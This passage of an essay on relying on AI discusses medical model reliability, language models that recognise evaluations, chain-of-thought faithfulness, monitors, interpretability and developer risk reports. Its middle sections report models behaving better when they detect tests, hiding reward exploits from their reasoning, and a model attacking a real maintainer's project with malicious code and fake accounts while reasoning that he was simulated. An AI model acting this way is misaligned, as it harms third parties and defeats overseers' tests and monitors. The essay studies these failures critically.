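Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

where m(t₀) is a list of measurements at deployment, m(tᵢ) is the same list after the update, Δ is the distance between them, and ε is a threshold chosen for the setting. Suppose overall accuracy rises from 95% to 96% while accuracy for patients over 75 falls from 90% to 84%. Adding the two changes gives a distance of seven points, so a threshold of five would trigger a notice, ideally a short one on the screen where the doctor makes the decision. If nobody had measured accuracy for patients over 75, the distance would be one point and there would be no notice. Like the reply to the range objection, this remedy works only if somebody has already chosen the right groups.

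### Reliable systems and lucky beliefs

Even a current test on the right group of patients shows how a system performs across many cases, while the doctor's belief is about one patient. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that a doctor who relies on an opaque system may therefore lack knowledge, however reliable the system is. In their example, a system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable and believes its prediction, which is true.

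Schmidt and colleagues start from the fact that AI systems sometimes malfunction. This one is opaque and the doctor cannot check whether its output is correct, so he could not tell if it had malfunctioned this time. The stakes for the patient are also high. They conclude that the doctor is lucky to have a true belief, and that a belief that is lucky in this way is not knowledge.

They support this conclusion with a version of the safety condition. The usual form, defended by Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa, is that a person knows something only if they could not easily have believed it falsely (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*). Someone who happens to read the correct time from a stopped clock fails this condition, since reading it a minute later would have given them a false belief.

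The doctor's belief might meet the usual condition, because it could not easily have been false if his system is working well and was never close to breaking down. Schmidt and colleagues' condition, Safety\*, depends instead on how easily the belief could be false *relative to the doctor's perspective*. From that perspective, a correct prediction and a malfunction look the same. If Safety\* is necessary for knowledge, the doctor does not know the patient's risk, despite his evidence that the system is reliable.

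One could object that this evidence also makes an error unlikely from the doctor's perspective, but a low probability of error does not always seem to be enough for knowledge. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets has overwhelming evidence that it will lose. Many philosophers still deny that she knows this before the draw, because very little would have to be different for her ticket to win.

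The objection that Safety\* rules out too much is harder to answer. Doctors rely on blood tests without understanding the chemistry, even though a faulty result can look exactly like a correct one. A defender could reply that a doctor can repeat a blood test or compare it with the patient's symptoms, but has no quick way to check a prediction about whether cancer will return. Waiting may not help either, because either outcome is consistent with a 20% risk. This reply is plausible, but it makes the lack of an independent check more important than opacity. On this view, reliance on an opaque system whose outputs a biopsy could confirm would be easier to justify than reliance on a readable formula whose outputs nobody could check.

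Other philosophers reject the safety condition itself. *Luck and normative achievements* compares knowledge with justified belief and morally worthy action. The latter two exclude some kinds of luck, but a person can achieve either even when things could easily have gone differently. If knowledge is a similar achievement, we should expect it to be compatible with the same kind of luck, so a belief that could easily have been false may still be knowledge.

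Reliance can be justified without knowledge. A lottery ticket holder does not know that she will lose, but she is justified in planning as if she will. Similarly, the doctor may be justified in recommending treatment because the system has been right about 98% of similar patients, even if he does not know that it is right about this one. Reliance requires only that the output be good enough for the purpose, and doctors constantly act on probabilities. If Schmidt and colleagues are right, the doctor should still avoid presenting the prediction to the patient as established fact, and should look for a second, independent source of evidence.

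An explanation could sometimes provide that check. *Critical Engagement* argues that transparency lets doctors assess a model's reasons much as they would a colleague's, and so gain knowledge. This works best when the reasons expose an error the doctor can recognise, such as another patient's family history in the record.

### Who is relying, and what depends on it

The percentages so far describe only the system. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) hold in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the whole process that produces a person's belief must be reliable, including how the person interprets the output. In their example, a rescue robot labels an object on its operator's screen "door, 100%". A new operator may conclude that the object is certainly a door. Someone who helped build the robot knows that the percentage is only the software's confidence score, and looks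 again. Both see the same output, but the builder forms beliefs more reliably.

This fills a gap in computational reliabilism, where reliability belongs to the computation and justification to the person who believes the result. The robot also maps radiation, but the map is designed for sources that are solid objects. A police officer who does not know this could walk into a contaminated laboratory that looks safe on the map. Training the officer would make the resulting beliefs more reliable without changing the software. A reliabilist can accept this point by testing people and systems together, as the breast-screening trial did.

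Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the level of reliability a belief needs depends on the moral stakes. They draw on a well-known case in epistemology. A driver who needs to make a deposit passes a bank on Friday, sees a long queue, and decides to come back on Saturday because she remembers that the bank is open then. She seems to know the bank will be open if missing the deposit would mean a small fine. If missing it would be disastrous, it seems that she does not know and ought to check, although her memory is equally good in both cases. The view that practical stakes affect knowledge or justification is called pragmatic encroachment.

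Philosophers who reject it say that the driver's evidence supports her belief equally well in both cases, and that the stakes affect only what she should do. Let p be the probability that an output is right, B the benefit of acting on it if it is right, and H the harm if it is wrong. Acting is better than not acting when pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently when

p > H / (H + B)

If the harm would be nine times the benefit, p must exceed 90%. The doctor could then follow the system for a typical patient, where p is 98%, but not for an atypical one, where p is 68%. If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, p must exceed 99%, so she should not follow the system for either patient.

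The two views have much the same implications for reliance, because relying on a system usually means acting on its output. A NASA technical memorandum offers a third view, on which the standard for "knowing" that a system is safe varies with the conversation. This would explain why people readily say they know that a complex system is safe, then take it back when an expert challenges them. On any of these views, an accuracy figure cannot show that a system is reliable enough until somebody has specified what the system will be used for and how serious each kind of error would be.

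### Certificates in place of personal understanding

Few doctors or police officers have time to check a system's test data, its recent updates and its accuracy for different groups. Schmidt and Blatt think that most people should rely on certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards.

The certifiers need some access to the system's design. Schmidt and Blatt propose that developers give them a "construction model", which lists the main parts of the system, how they interact, the important design choices, and the problems the developers expect. This is far less than a full account of how the system reaches each output, but without the model certifiers would have little idea what kinds of error to look for. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that computational reliabilism cannot avoid transparency altogether. On their account, somebody must inspect the system's design, but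 it need not be the person relying on the system.

Theunissen and Browning call for *institutional explanations*, which give medical professionals reasons to rely on a system in their own setting. These cover what the designers were trying to achieve, how they measured accuracy, how doctors took part in the design, and when the next audit is due. Theunissen and Browning compare an accuracy score to a surgical consent form, which reassures patients only because they already trust the institution of medicine.

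In one example, a woman had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy when an AI system predicted that another round would make her cancer much less likely to return. Her doctors pressed her to accept. They could not say how the developers had trained the system, which cancers it predicted best, or when anyone had last evaluated it. An explanation of her individual prediction would not have answered these questions, and the answers might have mattered more to her than the explanation.

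Institutional explanations give reasons to rely on a system but do not explain its outputs. They are also only as trustworthy as the institution that provides them. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) reports that Britain's National Health Service has identified 29 compliance steps for deploying AI, 20 of them legally necessary. A hospital could complete all 29 with a system that had never processed data from patients like its own. Schmidt and Blatt answer that people can reasonably trust certifiers where journalists, experts and the public are free to expose the certifiers' failures. This is a good reason to trust an established certifier, but a weaker reason to trust a new one, because nobody has had time to discover its mistakes.

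### What inspection found in two medical models

A certifier with access to a system might find a fault that its test results do not show. *Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an earlier project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, and according to one of them, asthma lowered a patient's risk. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule reflected a real pattern in the data, because hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A neural network was the most accurate model, but the researchers decided not to use it because it had presumably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

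Alex London replies that such a prediction is correct, because patients with asthma *who receive aggressive treatment* are less likely to die than some other patients. Theunissen and Browning agree, and say the problem was that the doctors wrongly assumed the model was comparing patients who received equal care. They doubt that a post-hoc explanation would have helped, because it would only have listed asthma as an important factor.

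This seems too pessimistic. An explanation that listed asthma as *lowering* the risk would not have told doctors why, but they could have worked it out from what they knew about intensive care. Someone also had to notice the odd prediction before an institution could explain it.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the fault. The test patients would have come from the same hospitals and received the same care as the patients in the training data, so test patients with asthma would have survived at the predicted rate. The danger arose only if hospitals used the prediction to send asthma patients home. A trial that sent them home could have revealed the problem, but patients would have died. A safer test would have been to change "asthma" to "no asthma" in a patient's record and see whether the predicted risk rose. This needs no access to the model's workings, but someone has to think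 of trying it. By contrast, a doctor reading through a list of rules may notice the problem without looking for it.

Testing worked better for the models that many researchers trained during the pandemic to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such models relied on shortcuts, features that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. As in Wu and Zhang's study, the images of the two groups, here patients with and without the disease, often came from different sources. The models did very well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted the lungs but also text markers near the edges of the X-rays.

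The test at other hospitals was enough to show that the models were unreliable there. Inspecting the models also pointed to a likely cause, which suggested what to change and what to test next. Inspection would have mattered more if the other hospitals had used the same text markers, because the models could then have passed the external test too.

In both cases, some test could have exposed the fault, but in the pneumonia case, inspecting the model gave people reason to suspect a fault and test for it. This supports Durán and Jongsma's suggestion that transparency can be one more indicator of reliability. Grote and colleagues describe a modest version of this view, in which explanations are at best an additional plausibility check after people have tested a model on representative data. They also describe Eamon Duede's stronger position. Scientists trust an instrument partly because they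 can assess the procedure it follows, and Duede argues that opacity prevents them from assessing a neural network in this way.

The modest version fits the medical cases better, except that an explanation that looks wrong can affect the case for relying on a system much more than one that looks sensible. A sensible-looking explanation adds only a little support, because a map that highlights the lungs does not show which feature of the lungs the model used, and the map itself may be wrong. But if a hospital learns that its system has been recognising the portable scanner used for the sickest patients, the system's 95% accuracy is no longer a good reason to rely on it for anyone scanned on a different machine.

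## Relying on language models that can tell when they are tested

A diagnostic network that receives a patient's results cannot tell whether they come from a trial or a ward, but a language model can sometimes tell when it is being tested, because it also reads the text around the task. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to sort referral letters and book appointments, and first tries it on 3,000 invented letters. If the patients have names like "Test Patient 14", or each letter contains one suspiciously neat dilemma, the model may treat the letters as a test. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. The term means only that something in the model's output or internal activity distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and does not imply consciousness.

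Every argument from a test record assumes that behaviour under test represents behaviour in use. In ordinary distribution shift, this assumption fails because the patients or the equipment change. When a language model behaves differently because it detects a test, the assumption fails because of the test itself, so running more tests of the same kind does not help. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and cut emissions only then. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model could learn in training to behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

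In the hospital's case, 3,000 letters without a failure would normally support a failure rate below about 0.1%. But suppose the model recognises a share r of the n tests and never fails when it does. Only the remaining tests carry information about ordinary use, and the upper bound rises from 3/n to

3 / ((1 − r)n)

The bound is 1% if the model recognises 90% of the letters, and about 10% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises them all, the clean record sets no limit. The hospital does not know r, so it does not know which bound applies.

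In the worst case, a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Recognition doesn't weaken the argument from testing if the model behaves the same way regardless, as a conscientious doctor does during an inspection. How much it weakens the argument depends on how often models recognise tests and whether they then behave differently.

### How often models recognise tests

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which were tests. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. An AUC of 0.83 means that the model rated a random test as more likely to be a test than a random piece of real use 83% of the time.

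A model that can tell, when asked, whether it is being tested may never raise the question unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the document a developer publishes about a model's properties) reported in September 2025 that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of automated audit transcripts. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, appears to show more evaluation awareness than the earlier Opus 4.6. Models can also learn a lot from their test environments. In April 2026, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, placed an AI agent in a sealed environment. Despite their precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was.

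Evidence also suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert rule-breaking, and the rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model's reasoning often included the possibility that it was being tested. When the researchers varied whether the reasoning treated the situation as a test, covert behaviour fell when it did and rose when it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

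A test can miss bad behaviour for other reasons too. In November 2025 UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research by three Anthropic models, but cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success. In 2026 it also tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did, but UK AISI advised caution about all these results because evaluation awareness was rising.

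### The UK institute's July incident

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. One exercise required Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve secret data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, though it no longer allows internet access by default. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

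In this case the error ran the other way. Mythos 5's reasoning described the maintainer, a real person, as a simulated "persona".

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulation with no internet access to replay the run from just before the attack. Models on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far, and the researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and had no part in the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "do not attack", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

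A hospital that asks a language model whether altering a patient's record would be wrong is testing the model's answers. Those answers may be a poor guide to how the model handles records in the middle of a long task.

The institute also built 100 varied simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Every model had a permitted target and could reach someone else's software project.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that its tools' results were fabricated |
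|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. They also wrote much more often that the task might be an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 wrote this in 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

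The model would have to recognise almost every test for recognition to explain the whole improvement. If a model attacked in 60% of the scenarios it took for ordinary exercises and in none that it recognised as tests, it would have to recognise about 98% of all scenarios to bring the overall rate down to 1%. So I think some real improvement is likely. But the model probably recognises tests more often than it writes that it does. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, although the question may have prompted some of these answers.

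GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. The model usually stated, correctly, that its tools' results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Its attacks still went beyond its instructions. Models also make such statements when they are wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, and they recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model recognises the test, because that recognition may have caused it.

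### What written reasoning reveals

Much of what the institute learned about the models' reasons came from their chains of thought, the text that many current models write before they act or answer. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reports the considerations that led to the output, so faithfulness is the fidelity of a model's own account. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, a chain of thought can help to produce the answer, much as rough working helps a student to solve a problem.

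In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how faithfully models' written reasoning reports what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. Further training on getting answers right raised faithfulness at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

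In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

With faithfulness this low, reasoning that does not mention a hint is weak evidence that the hint had no influence. Suppose a hint influences 100 out of 1,000 answers, and the reasoning mentions it in 25 of those 100. Of the 975 answers whose reasoning does not mention the hint, 75 still depend on it. A reader who finds no mention of the hint should lower their estimate of the probability that it influenced the answer only from 10% to about 7.7%.

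Later work found more favourable results for harder tasks. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything down, so these tests may be weak evidence about behaviour that takes several steps to plan. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the design in August 2025 with clues that were hard to use, and the models' reasoning almost always revealed that they had used the clues. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that the model needs to compute one.

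This distinction is central to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups. They argue that current models have to use written reasoning as working memory for sufficiently hard tasks, so a monitor that reads it can see some of the process. Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't have to, though this is less dependable. The paper calls this opportunity for monitoring fragile because new training methods or designs could make the text less informative. It recommends that developers measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train and release models. Training that rewards or penalises the reasoning itself is one concern, since a model may then learn to write reasoning that scores well. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had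 exposed its models' reasoning to such grading pressure "quite a lot".

The 2026 incidents also showed that visible reasoning can mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning". In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it cited the date being 2026, which was correct.

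Anthropic found the same pattern in September 2026 when it examined earlier incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during its own testing. In July it had reported that the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It later withdrew this explanation, admitting that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. In one experiment, its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies were much more likely than the original to treat the evidence as coming from a real system.

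Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards. The monitors caught the other incidents Anthropic tested them on but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor therefore needs to compare the reasoning with the evidence the model had. Even then, both the reasoning and the answers to questions come from the model under investigation, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge.

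### Whether it is necessary to look inside

A model may behave differently when tested, and its written reasoning may mislead, so its internal activity is an obvious place to look for better evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hoped for tools, which he compared to an MRI scan, that could reliably detect most problems in models by 2027 without depending on their outward behaviour. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he added that understanding how a model works could in principle let people infer what it would do in situations they cannot test. But he presented interpretability as one of several defences, along with training, monitoring and legislation.

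Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no current approach is likely to give high confidence that a model is safe. Interpretability tools make errors and leave much of a network unexplained, so failing to find signs of deception is weak evidence that a model is not deceptive. He thinks tests of a model's behavior also have serious limits, and recommends combining several imperfect checks, including interpretability. Consistent with this view, his team later turned to "pragmatic" interpretability, judging methods by whether they help with particular safety problems.

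Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 30%. If their errors are independent, the two together miss 6%. If the internal check misses every dangerous model that the behavioural test misses, it adds nothing, and the two together still miss 20%. Nobody has measured this overlap for real deception, because there is no large set of models known to be deceptive.

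In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the mechanistic approach of taking networks apart. They argue that years of work and heavy investment have produced little of practical use, and that a network too large to store in a person's head cannot be compressed into a short account of its parts, just as meteorologists do not forecast storms by following individual molecules. They still favour looking inside networks, but from the top down, by finding broad patterns of activity that represent something like honesty and then measuring or altering them.

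Events since then support parts of both cases. The 2026 findings about readable neurons make their pessimism about small components look too strong. But they recommended roughly the shift away from reverse-engineering whole models that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both made.

The most useful internal evidence so far has come from broad patterns of activity in the model. For the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic's researchers found patterns associated with recognising artificial situations and suppressed those patterns. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, though generally no more than earlier models. This experiment bears directly on the hospital's problem because the researchers tried to reduce r instead of guessing it. But the method depends on having found the right patterns, and suppressing them may disturb the model in other ways. In 2026, the system card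 for Mythos Preview reported that patterns associated with concealment were active while early versions of the model broke rules, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous.

In the Mythos 5 incident, evidence from the model's internal activity contributed less. Anthropic writes that it "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state. Replaying the run with altered evidence was more informative and required no access to the model's internal activity. In the replays, clearer signs that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did until they became unambiguous.

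Looking inside a model is useful but not strictly necessary, because its users can also monitor it in actual use, where there is no test to recognise. A hospital that uses a model to sort referral letters could start with a small share of them, have staff check every one, and expand slowly. This gives a representative record, provided the model does not behave differently because staff are checking. Monitoring works poorly for rare and irreversible failures, because the first failure may be the disaster it was meant to prevent. For these, evidence from inside the model is worth much more, even if it is imperfect.

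### What developers offer as grounds

Developers now publish long arguments that their models are acceptable to use. These resemble what UK AISI calls a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular context. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

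Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports the latter with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Other claims concern whether monitoring and security would prevent harm if a model were misaligned. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

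Several kinds of evidence support the conclusion, so it does not depend entirely on tests that a model might recognise. But Anthropic's later account of the earlier incidents gives reason for caution about the alignment assessment, because the company's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic also calls building representative alignment tests an open research problem. The evidence for its safeguards was better, because its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents.

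In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment argument (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change during the company's review.

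The institute published a template for such "inability" arguments in 2024. An inability argument justifies a narrower claim than that the model is trustworthy. In the earlier rule for acting on an output, p > H / (H + B), evidence of good alignment would raise p, the probability that the output is right, whereas evidence of limited capability lowers H, the harm if it is wrong. If H falls from 99 times the benefit B to equal B, the required p falls from 99% to 50%, although the model is no more likely to be right.

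The argument also depends on capability tests, and a model that recognised one might perform below its ability, so Anthropic needs its claim about concealed abilities. That claim is easier to support than one about good intentions, because researchers can train or prompt a model to perform as well as it can and measure the results.

A greater weakness is that the justification stops holding as models become more capable. In the institute's 100 scenarios, when Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, their written reasoning mainly cited a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. Opus 5 and several other models mainly cited harm or the limits of the task. A more capable model with the first group's dispositions would get past more of the obstacles, and attack rates did rise from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5. METR had much greater access to Anthropic's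 data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which again found the catastrophic risk low. But METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

The inability argument is of little help to the hospital. Any language model can lose a referral letter, and the model's probable inability to cause a catastrophe gives the doctor no reason to think that it has put this patient on the right list.

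## What explanations do to people's reliance in experiments

A doctor who doubts that the language model has put a patient on the right list could ask it to explain its choice, then accept the choice if the explanation made sense and correct it if not. Many calls for explainable AI rest on the hope that people will use explanations in this way.

Researchers often aim instead to make people trust AI more. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, sorted 172 papers on trust in AI by the ethical principles they discussed. Transparency and explainability came up in 108, far more than any other principle. Many of the researchers assumed that these features build trust, but the evidence was unclear. Explanations made people more willing to trust AI in some studies, while transparency reduced trust in others. Even where trust increases, this does not help a patient whose doctor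 trusts the system most when it is wrong.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Most experimenters call reliance *appropriate* when people follow correct advice and overrule wrong advice. To measure this, researchers ask people to answer alone, then show them the system's advice and ask for a final answer. If the person and the system agree from the start, the final answer reveals little about reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore uses two measures that cover only disagreements. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong.

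Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 patients, choosing among several diseases. Alone, she is right about 70 of them, and the system is right about 80. Both are right about 60 patients, only the doctor is right about 10, and only the system is right about 20. Both are wrong about the last 10, and they give different diagnoses. When she sees the system's advice without explanations, she switches to it for 12 of the 20 patients where only the system is right, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. She keeps her own diagnosis for 6 of the 10 patients where only she is right, so her relative self-reliance is also 60%. Her final diagnosis is right for 60 + 12 + 6 = 78 patients.

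Adding explanations could change her decisions in several ways:

| | No explanation | More trust | More deference | Better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice (of 20) | 12 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Keeps a correct first answer (of 10) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Swaps one wrong diagnosis for another (of 10) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Agrees with the system (of 100) | 79 | 84 | 90 | 81 |
| Final diagnosis is right (of 100) | 78 | 78 | 80 | 84 |

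In the "more trust" column, the doctor agrees with the system more often and might well tell a researcher that she trusts it more. But she has only replaced some of her own mistakes with the system's, so neither measure improves and her accuracy stays the same. With more deference, one measure rises to 80% and the other falls to 40%. Her accuracy improves slightly, but only to the level the hospital would get from the system alone. Both measures improve only if she gets better at telling good advice from bad.

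Real explanations can involve the same trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that showed similar examples with ones that listed important features. People who saw examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only features, but they kept correct first answers less often than people who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%.

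### Visible weights and overpriced bathrooms

An interpretable model seems to give people the best chance of spotting a mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight and whether people saw its weights. For ordinary apartments, the model's predictions were the same in every version.

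People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, so transparency helped them understand it. They also said they were slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale (0.23 standard deviations). That difference did not clearly reappear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and lower apartment prices. People who saw the weights also followed the predictions no more closely, although everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting them.

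The researchers also included a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who saw the weights could have noticed this, but they corrected the price less than people who did not see them. The repeat experiment had the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, meaning that people paid so much attention to the weights that they overlooked how unusual the apartment was. In a third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the harm from transparency did not appear. A fourth experiment tested this idea on 800 people by warning half of them that the apartment was unusual. Among those who were not warned, people who saw the weights did worse, as before, but seeing the weights made no significant difference among those who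 were warned.

These results fit the overload explanation well. The participants were members of the public using one model for one task, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms at once. Still, the results are good evidence against the assumption that showing people how a model works can only help them.

### Explanations as signs of competence

In many earlier studies, explanations seemed to make people more accurate, but the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%. Anything that made people defer to the AI more would have raised their accuracy, even if it didn't help them understand anything.

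Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some people saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. The researchers offered a bonus, but on the reviews nobody could earn it by always following the AI.

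For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations brought no significant improvement in this task or the other two.

Explanations had two opposite effects, which the averages don't show. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. We would expect this if people take any explanation, whether good or bad, as a sign of competence. For book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews for themselves, which may have made them more sceptical.

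The researchers also tried explanations written by an expert, to see whether better ones would help, and found no significant improvement. A later re-analysis, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), suggests another reason for the result: the explanations of the reviews contained very little that people did not already know. For example, someone who has just read that a beer tastes awful learns nothing when the system highlights "awful". A second study in the re-analysis looked at detecting deceptive text. People had more to learn from the explanations there, and all three kinds improved their decisions.

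### Clinicians with a biased model

A doctor could learn a lot from an explanation showing that a medical model based its answer on the wrong thing, whereas highlighted words in a beer review tell readers little. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published a trial with 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray.

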